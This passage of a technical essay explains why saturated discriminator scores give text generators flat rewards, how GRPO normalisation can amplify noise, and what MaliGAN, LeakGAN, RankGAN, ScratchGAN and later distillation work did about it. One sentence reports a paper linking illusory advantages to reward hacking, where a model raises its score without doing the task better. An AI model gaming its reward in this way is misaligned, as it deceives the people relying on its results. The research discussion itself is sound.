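The separability theorem applies only partly to text. A language model gives every possible sequence a nonzero probability, so real and generated text always overlap, although a discriminator can separate long texts in practice. The theorem is a much better fit for generators that use the Gumbel-softmax, because their blended words do not overlap with real ones.

### When only the scores reach the generator

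The expected policy gradient depends only on differences between rewards. If every text gets the same reward $c$, the expected gradient is zero, whether $c$ is 0.9 or 0.001, because the probabilities of all texts always sum to one. Subtracting a baseline from the rewards leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason.

Nearly constant rewards are nearly as bad. With the average reward as the baseline, the expected gradient for any one weight $\theta_i$ is the covariance between the reward and $\partial \log q_\theta(x) / \partial \theta_i$. A covariance can never exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

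$$\left| \frac{\partial \, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial \theta_i} \right| \leq \text{std}(R) \cdot \text{std}\!\left( \frac{\partial \log q_\theta(x)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)$$

The table compares the two problems for three batches of four samples. The slopes are taken with respect to the logit and given as average magnitudes. In the last column, the reward is the score itself.

| Scores in the batch | Slope of $\log(1 - D)$ | Slope of $-\log D$ | Standard deviation of rewards |
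|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 four times | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0 |
| 0.5 four times | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

In the second batch the discriminator is not dominant, but it gives every sample the same score, so a text generator trained by policy gradient could not learn from it. An image generator still could, by using the discriminator's derivatives. In the third batch the scores differ, so the policy gradient works.

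The generator can still change when its expected gradient is zero. Without a baseline, the updates that raise the probability of each sampled text do not cancel out in a small batch, so the generator drifts at random, and faster when the constant reward is large.

Lu and colleagues attribute SeqGAN's difficulty to vanishing gradients caused by scores of almost zero, which conflates small scores with small differences between scores. Their own example shows that the differences matter. Two discriminators rank the same five sentences in the same order, but one gives the three ungrammatical sentences scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, while the other gives them $10^{-10}$, $10^{-15}$ and $10^{-20}$. The rankings are equally good, but only the first set of scores provides usable differences for the policy gradient.

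### Four samples with scores near zero

Suppose a dominant discriminator scores four sampled answers to the same prompt at 0.001, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.004. The scores have a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of about 0.0012. The last two columns of the table show the effect of a 0.001 error that raises the scores of samples 1 and 3 and lowers those of samples 2 and 4.

| Sample | Score | Advantage without normalising | Normalised advantage | Score with noise | Normalised advantage with noise |
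|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.82 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 | 0.001 | −1.41 |
| 3 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −0.82 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 1.63 | 0.003 | 1.41 |

Without normalisation, this group would hardly affect training, because a group with scores from 0.2 to 0.8 has advantages more than a hundred times as large. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which makes this group's advantages about 800 times larger and gives it as much weight as any other. But noise has turned sample 2 from an average answer into the worst of the four, so the update now strongly discourages it.

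Normalising cannot fix this, because it multiplies every advantage in the group by the same positive number. The advantages keep the same order and signs, and the errors grow as much as the real differences. If the four true scores had all been 0.002, the same noise would have produced normalised advantages of 1, −1, 1 and −1, and the generator would have received a full-sized update based only on noise.

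*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) analyses how often noise reverses the sign of an advantage. If each score has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error left after subtracting the mean of $G$ scores has standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1 - 1/G}$. With $\sigma = 0.001$ and four samples, that is about 0.00087. Sample 1's advantage would then have the wrong sign about 12% of the time, and sample 4's about 1%. Sample 2's true advantage is zero, so noise alone determines the direction of its update.

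An error of 0.001 is large for scores this small. The logits of samples 1 and 4 differ by about 1.4, which could reflect a real difference in quality, and rescaling the rewards is meant to recover such differences. The reliability of a normalised update depends on how precise the discriminator's scores are near zero. Training does little to make them precise there, because separating real from generated text does not require ranking the generated texts.

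Experiments with other learned rewards suggest that the amplified noise matters. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compared GRPO with and without the division, using a reward model trained on preferences. Removing the division improved the quality and variety of the answers, but it made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the same problem in image generation, where reward models often give near-identical scores to all images in a group. It calls the result an "illusory advantage" and presents it as the cause of reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better.

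Normalising the reward does not always damage training. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026), a language model recommended items and was rewarded with the share of up to 40 people who had named each one. After normalising, an item named by one person could earn the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One training run diverged under this reward. Another model, trained with a control on output length, had no trouble, and normalising within groups helped it, so the paper treats the 40-fold amplification as a worst case.

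### Flat rewards in reinforcement finetuning

Training on a reward with little spread is a problem well beyond GANs. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a bound on the expected gradient for a single prompt:

$$\left\| \nabla_\theta V \right\| \leq 6 L \gamma \cdot \text{std}(R)^{2/3}$$

$V$ is the expected reward for the prompt, $L$ is the length of the output, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a model can be stuck far from the best answer. A similar bound holds for PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update moves the model.

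Razin and colleagues looked for prompts with almost no spread in reward in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three datasets had many such prompts with a low average reward. On these prompts, the pretrained model often continued the input instead of doing the task, so all its likely outputs were about equally bad. Reinforcement learning changed the rewards on these prompts much less than on others, and it did worse relative to supervised training on the datasets where they were common.

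Poor exploration could also have explained this, because a model that rarely samples a good answer gets a poor estimate of the gradient. To rule this out, Razin and colleagues built classification tasks with so few possible outputs that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. Supervised training quickly reached the maximum reward, but reinforcement learning still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on inputs with little spread in reward, so a flat reward is enough to stall training even without poor exploration.

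On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning reached an average training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and a bonus for varied output each lowered the reward. A higher learning rate enlarges the update for the whole batch, so prompts whose rewards vary little still contribute almost nothing compared with the rest. Supervised training beforehand raised the average reward to 0.54, because the model then produced some good answers, which made its rewards vary more.

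In later work, *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a language model can learn arbitrarily slowly from a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly, if the reward model gives nearly the same reward to all the answers the language model is likely to produce. To test this, they used one strong reward model in place of human judgement. They then shrank the differences between its scores without changing the ranking, and trained a language model with 2.8 billion weights on the compressed scores. For comparison, they trained the same language model on five ordinary reward models.

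| Reward used for training | Variance of the reward | Pairs of the model's own answers ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed, perfect ranking | 0.11 | 100% |
| Stand-in for human judgement | 0.26 | 100% |
| Five ordinary reward models | 0.31 to 0.63 | 59% to 66% |

True quality, measured with the stand-in, rose much more slowly under the compressed reward than under the less accurate models. Across all the rewards, variance correlated at 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one epoch, and a combination of variance and accuracy correlated at 0.94. For the first few epochs, training on an ordinary reward model could even work better than training on the stand-in directly. The benefit was temporary, because with longer training true quality levelled off sooner under the inaccurate models and could fall.

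A dominant discriminator may train the generator even less well than its compressed rewards suggest. Razin and colleagues measured a reward model's accuracy at comparing a language model's answers with one another, whereas a discriminator's accuracy measures how well it tells real text from generated text. A discriminator can do that correctly 99.9% of the time and still rank the generator's own samples badly. Razin and colleagues also showed that the same reward model can give clearly different rewards to one language model's answers and nearly equal rewards to another's, so a discriminator's usefulness depends on the generator it is paired with.

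### Prompts whose answers are all right or all wrong

The simplest case of a flat reward arises in training on mathematics problems, where a program checks each answer. If right answers earn 1, wrong ones earn 0 and the model is right with probability $p$, the expected gradient for a problem is

$$\nabla_\theta V = p(1 - p) \, \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log q_\theta$ over right answers minus its average over wrong ones. Dividing by the standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1 - p)}$, leaves $\sqrt{p(1 - p)} \, \Delta$. As *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) puts it, the size of a GRPO update "is the group's disagreement". When all the sampled answers agree, every advantage is zero and normalising has nothing to enlarge.

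Groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong are common for easy and hard problems. A model that solves a problem 99% of the time gets all 16 sampled answers right in 85% of groups, and one that solves it 1% of the time gets all 16 wrong equally often. *DAPO* (2025) reports that the share of problems with only right answers kept growing during training, so fewer and fewer problems in each batch contributed to the update. Its remedy, dynamic sampling, discards every problem whose answers are all right or all wrong and draws new ones until the batch is full. Adding it as the last of several changes raised accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%, the largest gain of any single change. The model also needed fewer training steps, which made up for the extra sampling.

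Later work found drawbacks to this filter. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that it concentrates training on medium-difficulty problems and discards the hard ones at the edge of the model's ability. It proposes drawing more answers for hard problems instead. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025), accuracy peaked around step 75, after which dynamic sampling held back further improvement and increased the computation per step.

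Discarding uniform groups also biases the ones that remain, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026). Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and draws eight answers. The remaining groups nearly always contain one right answer, so the model appears to solve the problem 12.5% of the time. The right answer gets a normalised advantage of about 2.6, when the true success rate would give it 9.9. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) raises the advantage of right answers to hard problems and reports better accuracy than GRPO on seven mathematics benchmarks. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) added artificial wrong answers to groups with only right ones and found that making advantages larger is not enough on its own.

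Filtering out groups with identical rewards works in mathematics because other problems still produce a mix of right and wrong answers. A dominant discriminator makes the rewards nearly equal for almost every prompt, so few useful groups are left to replace the ones removed. Its scores are also almost never identical, so the filter would keep the four samples scored between 0.001 and 0.004, and GRPO would train on them as strongly as on a group with large differences in reward.

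## Can a saturated reward be made informative again?

A saturated reward can be made partly informative again. A formula applied to the discriminator's scores can enlarge small differences until the generator can learn from them, but it cannot correct mistakes in how the scores rank the samples. Improving the ranking requires changing the discriminator itself, through the texts it compares or the loss it minimises. Researchers have tried both approaches since 2017.

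### Recovering the density ratio

Che, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, introduced MaliGAN, which replaces the reward $D$ with $D/(1 - D)$. For an ideal discriminator, $D = p/(p + q)$, so the new reward equals $p/q$. Used as a reward, this ratio turns the policy gradient into the gradient of likelihood training:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \nabla_\theta \log q(x)\right] = \sum_x p(x) \nabla_\theta \log q(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[\nabla_\theta \log q(x)]$$

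The generator thus gets the likelihood update while sampling only its own text. In the two-sentence language, a generator that writes "It is raining" 40% of the time and "The train is late" 60% of the time gets rewards of 1.25 and 0.83. Multiplying each reward by how often the generator writes that sentence gives 0.5, the sentence's share of real text.

The ratio makes for a noisy estimate. A text that is a thousand times more common in real text than in the generator's output earns a reward of 1,000, but the generator hardly ever samples it. Che and colleagues therefore divide each reward $r_i = D(x_i)/(1 - D(x_i))$ by the total for the batch and subtract a baseline:

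$$w_i = \frac{r_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j} - b$$

Before the baseline $b$ is subtracted, the weights add up to one however small the scores are, so the generator can learn something whenever some samples score higher than others. Subtracting $b = 1/m$ from each of the $m$ weights makes them sum to zero. Che and colleagues state that $b = 1$ makes the sum zero, but in their own formula that value would push down the probability of nearly every sample.

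The full version of MaliGAN keeps the first words of a real sentence, samples several completions and normalises their weights only within that group, so one very high-scoring completion cannot take all the weight from the other sentences in the batch. GRPO later grouped answers to the same prompt in a similar way.

MaliGAN reached a perplexity of 123.8 on the Penn Treebank, a standard corpus for language modelling, compared with 138.2 for likelihood training. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. Che and colleagues argue that their update still moves the generator towards the data when the discriminator is less confident than the ideal discriminator. Their argument does not cover a discriminator that has overfitted and become more confident than the ideal.

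### Keeping only the order of the scores

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2017), in *Long Text Generation via Adversarial Training with Leaked Information*, introduced LeakGAN, which discards the size of the scores. It ranks the $B$ samples in a batch from highest to lowest and gives each one the reward

$$R_i = \sigma\left(12 \left(0.5 - \frac{\text{rank}(i)}{B}\right)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. Every batch gets the same set of rewards, so their mean and variance never change. LeakGAN does this separately at each token position, using the average scores from rollouts.

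The table applies both methods to the four samples that a dominant discriminator scored between 0.001 and 0.004.

| Sample | Score | MaliGAN weight | Weight minus its mean | Rank-based reward | Reward minus its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.047 | −0.328 |
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.250 | 0.000 | 0.500 | 0.124 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.002 | −0.373 |
| 4 | 0.004 | 0.501 | 0.251 | 0.953 | 0.577 |

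MaliGAN's weights preserve proportions, so sample 4 gets four times the weight of sample 1. After subtracting the mean, they are also almost exactly proportional to the GRPO advantages for the same samples (−0.82, 0, −0.82 and 1.63). The two methods differ when scores are high and close together. For scores of 0.501, 0.502, 0.501 and 0.504, GRPO would give the same advantages as before, but MaliGAN's centred weights would shrink to 0.002 or less in magnitude because the ratios differ by only about 1%.

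The rank-based reward differs between samples even when their scores are equal. Samples 1 and 3 have the same score, but one gets a reward of 0.047 and the other 0.002, and how the sorting program breaks the tie decides which gets which. If all four samples had scored 0.002, their rewards would still range from 0.002 to 0.953.

All such methods are limited because they use only the scores, not the text. If a discriminator gives a good sentence and a bad one the same score, no formula can separate them except by chance. If it scores the bad one higher, any formula that preserves the order will also reward the bad one more. Noise of 0.001 made sample 2 the lowest-scoring of the four, so it would also have received the lowest MaliGAN weight and the lowest rank-based reward.

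Rescaling can help when the discriminator ranks the samples well but its scores are too close together, as with the compressed reward in Razin and colleagues' experiment.

### Comparing samples with human text

RankGAN, which Lin, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Ranking for Language Generation*, introduced, replaces the real-or-generated classifier with a network that ranks sentences. The network turns each sentence into a list of features and measures the cosine similarity $\alpha(s \mid u)$ between a sentence $s$ and a human-written reference $u$. The score depends on how that similarity compares with those of the other sentences in a set $C$:

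$$P(s \mid u, C) = \frac{\exp(\gamma \, \alpha(s \mid u))}{\sum_{s' \in C \cup \{s\}} \exp(\gamma \, \alpha(s' \mid u))}$$

The reward is the average of this score over several references. The ranker learns to place human sentences above generated ones, while the generator learns to write sentences that the ranker places above human ones.

Lin and colleagues suggest that relative scores reduce the vanishing gradient problem, but the bounded similarity measure may matter more than the ranking. Cosine similarity lies between −1 and 1, so with $\gamma = 1$ and one human sentence for comparison, the reward cannot fall below about 0.12. A larger $\gamma$ or a larger comparison set lowers this floor. Even with the floor, different sentences can receive nearly equal rewards.

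RankGAN scored 8.247 on SeqGAN's synthetic test, against 8.736 for SeqGAN. In a test with 28 English speakers, RankGAN's image captions got an average rating of 4.61 out of 10, compared with 3.44 for SeqGAN's and 6.42 for human-written captions.

### Giving the generator the discriminator's features

LeakGAN also gives its generator much more information than a single score. Its discriminator computes a list of features for a text (1,720 numbers in one experiment) and then reduces them to a score. After every word, LeakGAN passes the features of the text so far to the generator.

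The generator has two parts. A recurrent network called the Manager turns the features into a goal, which is the direction they should change in over the next four words. A second network, the Worker, uses recent goals to choose the next word. Training favours goals that lead to high scores and rewards the Worker when the features move in the goal's direction, so the generator gets feedback throughout the text. ScratchGAN, by de Masson d'Autume and colleagues, provides this feedback more simply, with a discriminator that scores every token.

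On synthetic sequences of 40 tokens, LeakGAN had a negative log-likelihood of 7.19, compared with 10.31 for SeqGAN and 4.07 for the network that generated the data. In a survey, 62 people judged LeakGAN's news sentences to be real 55% of the time, SeqGAN's 24% and actual news sentences 65%.

It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from better adversarial feedback. Guo and colleagues report that LeakGAN was already ahead before adversarial training began, so the architecture must have helped. They also alternated adversarial training with likelihood training, for example running one likelihood epoch after every 15 adversarial epochs.

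### Comparing samples with the generator's earlier text

Early in training, a generated sentence almost always loses a comparison with a human one. *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) therefore compares new sentences with earlier ones from the same generator. Its discriminator reads two sentences and estimates the probabilities that the first is better, worse or indistinguishable in quality. The reward is initially the probability of "better" minus a tenth of the probability of "worse".

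Most of the discriminator's training pairs are drawn from real and generated text, with a real sentence labelled as better than a generated one and two sentences from the same source labelled as indistinguishable. From these pairs alone, the discriminator could learn that all generated sentences are equally bad. Zhou and colleagues therefore added pairs of generated sentences from early and late in likelihood training, labelling the later one as better. Unlike rescaling the reward, this teaches the discriminator to rank generated sentences. The labels assume that later sentences are better, which is probably true on average but not for every pair.

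SeqGAN's discriminator gave one sentence from early in training, "a man holding a suitcase holding a phones", a reward of 0.018. Comparing it with a real sentence gave a reward of 0.051, and comparing it with an earlier generated sentence gave 0.561. For a much better sentence from late in training, the three rewards were 0.825, 0.438 and 0.086. The generator thus gets a smaller reward for repeating a good sentence once it can write many others like it, which should also reduce mode collapse. These are only two examples, chosen to illustrate the idea.

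Zhou and colleagues ran each method five times on image captions and on longer news sentences. The perplexities in the table measure how improbable the generated text is under a separate pretrained language model. The ratings are out of 5.

| Method | Captions, perplexity | Captions, human rating | News, perplexity | News, human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood training | 338 | 2.96 | 703 | 2.35 |
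| SeqGAN | 307 | 3.26 | 744 | 2.19 |
| MaliGAN | 344 | 3.14 | 825 | 2.24 |
| RankGAN | 391 | 2.91 | 975 | 2.05 |
| Self-adversarial learning | 231 | 3.84 | 613 | 2.65 |

None of the three older GANs beat likelihood training on news text, so the advantages reported for MaliGAN and RankGAN did not appear in this test. Self-adversarial learning did better on both measures of quality, but its text was somewhat less varied than text from likelihood training.

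Further tests on the captions suggest that the gain came from the comparisons. Perplexity rose from 231 to 277 when the discriminator compared samples with real text instead of the generator's earlier output. It rose to 342, about the level of likelihood training, when the reward was the difference between an ordinary discriminator's scores for the new and old sentences. Both scores were near zero, so their difference was too, and the generator had little to learn from.

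### Which function of the score to use

The generator's reward can be any increasing function of the discriminator's score, $D$. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compared four such functions on tasks such as fixing bugs, where a program can check the answer. A wrong answer gets no reward, and a correct one gets a reward that depends on $D$. Training with this reward kept most of the accuracy gains of ordinary reinforcement learning while making the output more like human work.

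One option is the logit, $\log(D/(1 - D))$. With an ideal discriminator it equals $\log(p/q)$, and its average over the generator's samples is minus the reverse KL. That average is never positive, so a correct answer would on average earn no more than a wrong one, and usually less. The logit is also unbounded in both directions. A text that is $10^{20}$ times rarer in real text than in the generator's output gets a reward of −46, which can outweigh the rest of the batch, and such extreme values raise the variance of the policy gradient.

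Damani and colleagues chose $D$ itself, which always lies between 0 and 1. With an ideal discriminator, its average is

$$\sum_x q(x) \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)} = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{4} \sum_x \frac{(p(x) - q(x))^2}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

The last sum is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap. A higher average reward therefore means a smaller divergence. This relation is only approximate during training, because the formula assumes that the discriminator adapts immediately, while a policy-gradient step holds it fixed. The other two options, $\log(1 + D/(1 - D))$ and $\sqrt{D/(1 - D)}$, are never negative but have no upper limit. Damani and colleagues used $D$ in all their experiments, so their case against the alternatives is theoretical.

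A bounded reward saturates more easily than an unbounded one. The logits of the four samples in the earlier table differ by up to 1.4, but their scores differ by at most 0.003. Damani and colleagues also do not divide advantages by the standard deviation, so a dominant discriminator would leave their generator with almost no update. To avoid this, they pause the discriminator's training when it becomes too accurate.

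### Flat groups under a pairwise loss

Some recent discriminators have no final sigmoid, so their scores can take any value. The system in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* uses one to train a student model to imitate a stronger teacher. For each prompt, a pairwise loss compares the score $s(y)$ of the teacher's answer with the score $s_i$ of each of the student's $N$ answers:

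$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} -\log \sigma(s(y) - s_i) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{s_i - s(y)}\right)$$

This is the Bradley–Terry loss, which is also commonly used to train reward models. It depends only on the gaps between the teacher's score and the student's scores, so the student's answers can have clearly different scores even if the teacher's answer scores higher than all of them.

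Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, proved that the loss nevertheless favours equal scores for the student's answers. The function $\log(1 + e^x)$ is strictly convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average over several scores exceeds its value at their mean unless all the scores are equal. For example, if the teacher's answer scores 2, student scores of −1 and 1 give an average loss of 0.18, while two scores of 0 give 0.13.

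The original GAN loss has the same property, because $-\log(1 - D)$ is also a strictly convex function of the logit. The proof holds the teacher's score and the student's mean score fixed, but both change during training. It therefore shows a pressure towards equal scores, but not that the scores must become equal.

Cui and colleagues measured the effect in a 1,500-step run with GPT-5 as the teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student. They divided the standard deviation of the scores in each group of eight answers by the standard deviation across all answers at that step. This relative spread was below 0.15 in about 8.5% of groups and below 0.25 in about 15%, with little change over the run. For a 1-billion-parameter student, doubling the group size reduced the share of groups below 0.15 only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

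They made two corrections. The first adds a penalty to the discriminator's loss. It sorts the student's scores from lowest to highest, $s_{(1)} \leq \dots \leq s_{(N)}$, and compares them with evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution around their mean $\mu$:

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} \left(s_{(j)} - \mu - \Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{j - 0.5}{N}\right)\right)^2$$

$\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For eight answers, the targets run from 1.53 below the mean to 1.53 above it, so a group with equal scores receives a clear penalty.

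The second correction changes the rewards just before GRPO computes the advantages. It standardises the scores in each group to values $z_i$ and replaces each with $\text{sign}(z_i)|z_i|^{1.5}$. This preserves the order but widens the gaps between answers far from the mean. The effect is small for the four samples in the earlier table, where sample 4's advantage rises from 1.63 to 1.67.

With both corrections, the share of groups below 0.15 did not exceed 1.9% in any third of the run. Each group that remained flat consisted of eight identical answers, which no discriminator could have told apart. On held-out prompts, with another language model as the judge, the student's win rate against reference answers rose from 25.1% to 45.3%, compared with 53.2% for the teacher. Quality improved with every student, teacher and test set that Cui and colleagues tried, and human raters found the same trend.

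The next table shows the judge's average scores for the student with 3 billion weights.

| Corrections | After one adversarial epoch | After two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.44 | 48.52 |
| Penalty on the discriminator | 47.52 | 49.60 |
| Power transform | 48.88 | 48.95 |
| Both | 50.19 | 50.27 |

The power transform only rescales the scores, and alone it added about 0.4 points. The penalty lowered quality at first but added about a point after two epochs. It spreads the scores out in whatever order they already have, so it does not teach the discriminator which answers are better. The gains therefore suggest that this order was already useful. The size of the gaps between scores seems to have been useful too, since replacing the power transform with a rank transform lowered the score of a student with 1.5 billion weights from 47.36 to 46.69.

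## Does it help to hold the discriminator back?

Holding the discriminator back helps when it prevents memorisation or keeps the reward from changing too abruptly. It can also backfire, because a discriminator that has learned too little rewards the wrong texts.

Theory and practice seem to conflict on how strong the discriminator should be. Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 proof assumes the best possible discriminator for the current generator, because only that discriminator gives the correct ratio of $p$ to $q$. In practice, a discriminator that learns too fast soon gives every generated text nearly the same score, and the generator stops learning. One response is to leave the discriminator alone and change the loss or rescale the rewards. Another is to limit how often the discriminator trains, how confident its predictions can be, or what input it receives.

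### Capable and overfitted discriminators

Part of the conflict comes from two meanings of "best possible". The proof compares the generator with the true distribution of real text, but training uses a finite corpus. Let $\hat{p}$ give each of the corpus's $N$ texts a probability of $1/N$ and every other text a probability of zero. The discriminator with the lowest training loss is then

$$\hat{D}(x) = \frac{\hat{p}(x)}{\hat{p}(x) + q(x)}$$

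The optimal discriminator for a training corpus gives a score of 0 to every sentence outside that corpus, however good the sentence is. A generator that writes new sentences therefore gets the same reward for all of them, so the reward provides no training signal. Training a large discriminator for a long time on a small corpus moves it towards this optimum.

A discriminator can reach high accuracy on its training data by memorising texts or, as a capable one does, by relying on differences that hold for real text in general. High training accuracy alone is therefore not a reason to hold a discriminator back.

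### Training the discriminator less

The simplest way to hold the discriminator back is to train it less often. When Yu and colleagues varied SeqGAN's training schedule on synthetic sequences, the problem was too little discriminator training. With many generator updates per round of discriminator training, the generator improved quickly at first, but the discriminator fell behind and its scores became misleading. Training the discriminator for more epochs per round reduced the instability. Training was stable when the generator trained only briefly before each discriminator update.

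Performance improved further when the discriminator trained on several new sets of generated sequences per round, each combined with the same real ones. New samples give the discriminator more information about the generator, while extra epochs on the same samples make memorisation more likely. These generators had already converged under likelihood training, so the discriminator began with a smaller advantage than it would have against a weak generator.

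Two other experiments varied how accurate the discriminator was when adversarial training began, by stopping its pretraining at different points. In *Improving Neural Machine Translation with Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017), Chinese–English translation was best when the discriminator started at an accuracy of about 0.8, and worse at 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95. *Adversarial Grammatical Error Correction* (2020) reports poor results at 0.6, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.9, and settles on 0.7 to 0.75. So a starting accuracy of 0.7 was too low for translation but suitable for correcting grammar.

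Both papers explain the two extremes by saying that a weak discriminator gives poor guidance and a strong one penalises nearly everything. But a discriminator whose pretraining is stopped early has learned less and is also less confident, and these experiments cannot separate the two effects. They also control the discriminator's strength only at the start of training, after which it keeps learning.

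### Regularisation, label smoothing and noise

Regularisation makes memorisation harder without reducing the number of updates. SeqGAN's discriminator used both dropout and weight decay. Dropout switches off a random part of the network at each training step, so the discriminator cannot depend on any single feature. Weight decay penalises the large weights that a network needs to produce extreme scores.

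Label smoothing limits confidence directly. The discriminator's target for real text becomes 0.9 instead of 1, while the target for generated text stays at 0. Repeating the earlier derivation with these targets gives an ideal score of

$$D(x) = 0.9 \, \frac{p(x)}{p(x) + q(x)}$$

Label smoothing caps the ideal score for any text at 0.9, which discourages the discriminator from producing extreme logits. But it also lowers the scores of generated texts by 10%, so it does not spread out rewards that are already close together.

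Flipping a random 10% of the labels has the same average effect as using targets of 0.9 and 0.1. Both change the ideal score from $D^*$ to $0.1 + 0.8D^*$. The reward can no longer fall below 0.1, but the normalised advantages in GRPO stay the same. If smoothing or label noise helps a policy-gradient generator, it must be by making an imperfect discriminator overfit less.

Adding noise to the texts themselves does change what the discriminator can detect. In the earlier example, half of the real tokens and 60% of the generated ones were common words. Suppose random tokens, equally likely to be common or rare, replace half the tokens in every text, real or generated. The generator's share of common words falls to 55%, and the overlap per token rises from 0.995 to 0.9987. The discriminator now needs about four times as much text for the same guaranteed accuracy. But the noise hides serious mistakes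 as easily as trivial differences.

### Skipping updates and averaging weights

Some recent systems monitor the discriminator's accuracy throughout training and skip its updates when that accuracy is too high. Damani and colleagues first train the discriminator alone for 20 steps. After that, they update it only when its accuracy on the latest generated answers is below 0.8.

In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) use a similar rule for language models whose only reward comes from a discriminator. They skip updating the discriminator when a running average of its accuracy exceeds 0.90 for multiplication problems or 0.75 for other tasks. They skip at most 20 or 50 updates in a row.

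While its updates are skipped, the discriminator stays fixed, so the generator can learn to exploit its errors. The discriminator's accuracy eventually falls, and its training resumes. The rule limits how far the discriminator gets ahead but does not improve how it ranks generated texts against one another.

Averaging the discriminator's weights slows the reward's changes in a different way. In their hardest task, writing grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues keep two copies of the discriminator. One copy trains normally, with weights $\phi$. The other supplies the rewards, and its weights $\bar{\phi}$ follow slowly:

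$$\bar{\phi} \leftarrow 0.995 \, \bar{\phi} + 0.005 \, \phi$$

After about 140 updates, the old weights still make up half of the average. Averaging smooths out sudden swings, but the generator then trains against a partly outdated discriminator, which can itself cause mode collapse.

Both teams combined several stabilising measures, so their results do not show how much each measure contributed. Bou and colleagues also found that larger discriminators gave better rewards, which suggests that limiting how fast the discriminator learns is safer than limiting its size.

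### ScratchGAN

ScratchGAN (de Masson d'Autume et al., 2019) is a word-level language GAN trained without likelihood pretraining. Its training method regularised the discriminator but also gave the generator more detailed and less noisy feedback.

The discriminator is a recurrent network that reads a sentence one token at a time and estimates after each token whether the text so far is real. The reward for token $t$ is

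$$r_t = 2D(x_1, \dots, x_t) - 1$$

which lies between −1 and 1. Each token also gets credit for later rewards, reduced by a factor $\gamma$ for every step:

$$R_t = \sum_{s=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,s-t} r_s$$

The best $\gamma$ on a corpus of news sentences was 0.23, so a reward two tokens later counted for only about 5% of its full value. On Wikipedia text, the best $\gamma$ was 0.79.

Rewards for each token matter most early in training. An untrained generator's complete sentences are obviously fake, so their scores would all be close to zero. Their first word or two may still look real, and scoring every prefix lets the generator learn from those words.

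ScratchGAN reduces the noise in the policy gradient by averaging it over large batches of 512 news sentences or 768 Wikipedia sentences. Its discriminator uses dropout, weight decay and layer normalisation, which keeps the values inside each layer on a similar scale.

De Masson d'Autume and colleagues mainly measured quality by the Fréchet distance. A pretrained encoder turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the measure compares the mean and spread of these numbers for real and generated text, with a lower distance being better. They started from an earlier SeqGAN-like design without pretraining and added their changes one after another. Larger batches helped most, and regularising the discriminator also helped substantially. The complete system, ScratchGAN, reached a distance of 0.015, against 0.084 for the earlier design. The additions included pretrained word vectors, so the system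 was not trained entirely from scratch.

Training was also stable. Across 50 random seeds, the mean distance was 0.018 with a standard deviation of 0.0008, and no run diverged or collapsed. Varying the settings within a broad range gave a mean distance of 0.021.

ScratchGAN's text was still poor. Its perplexity on held-out news was 154, compared with 42 for likelihood training and 5,725 for random guessing. Likelihood training minimises perplexity, so this measure favours it, and ScratchGAN had a slightly better Fréchet distance. But ScratchGAN's samples were often ungrammatical. One sentence begins "We do not go the Blues because that I spent in ten months".

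ScratchGAN's discriminator had a learning rate about 100 times the generator's on news and about 18 times on Wikipedia. De Masson d'Autume and colleagues also found that a discriminator could give useful feedback as long as its scores for real and generated text were distinct, even if they were not near 1 and 0.

They list several other approaches that failed or made no difference, without giving figures:

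- Five discriminator updates per generator update did not work, although one or two did.
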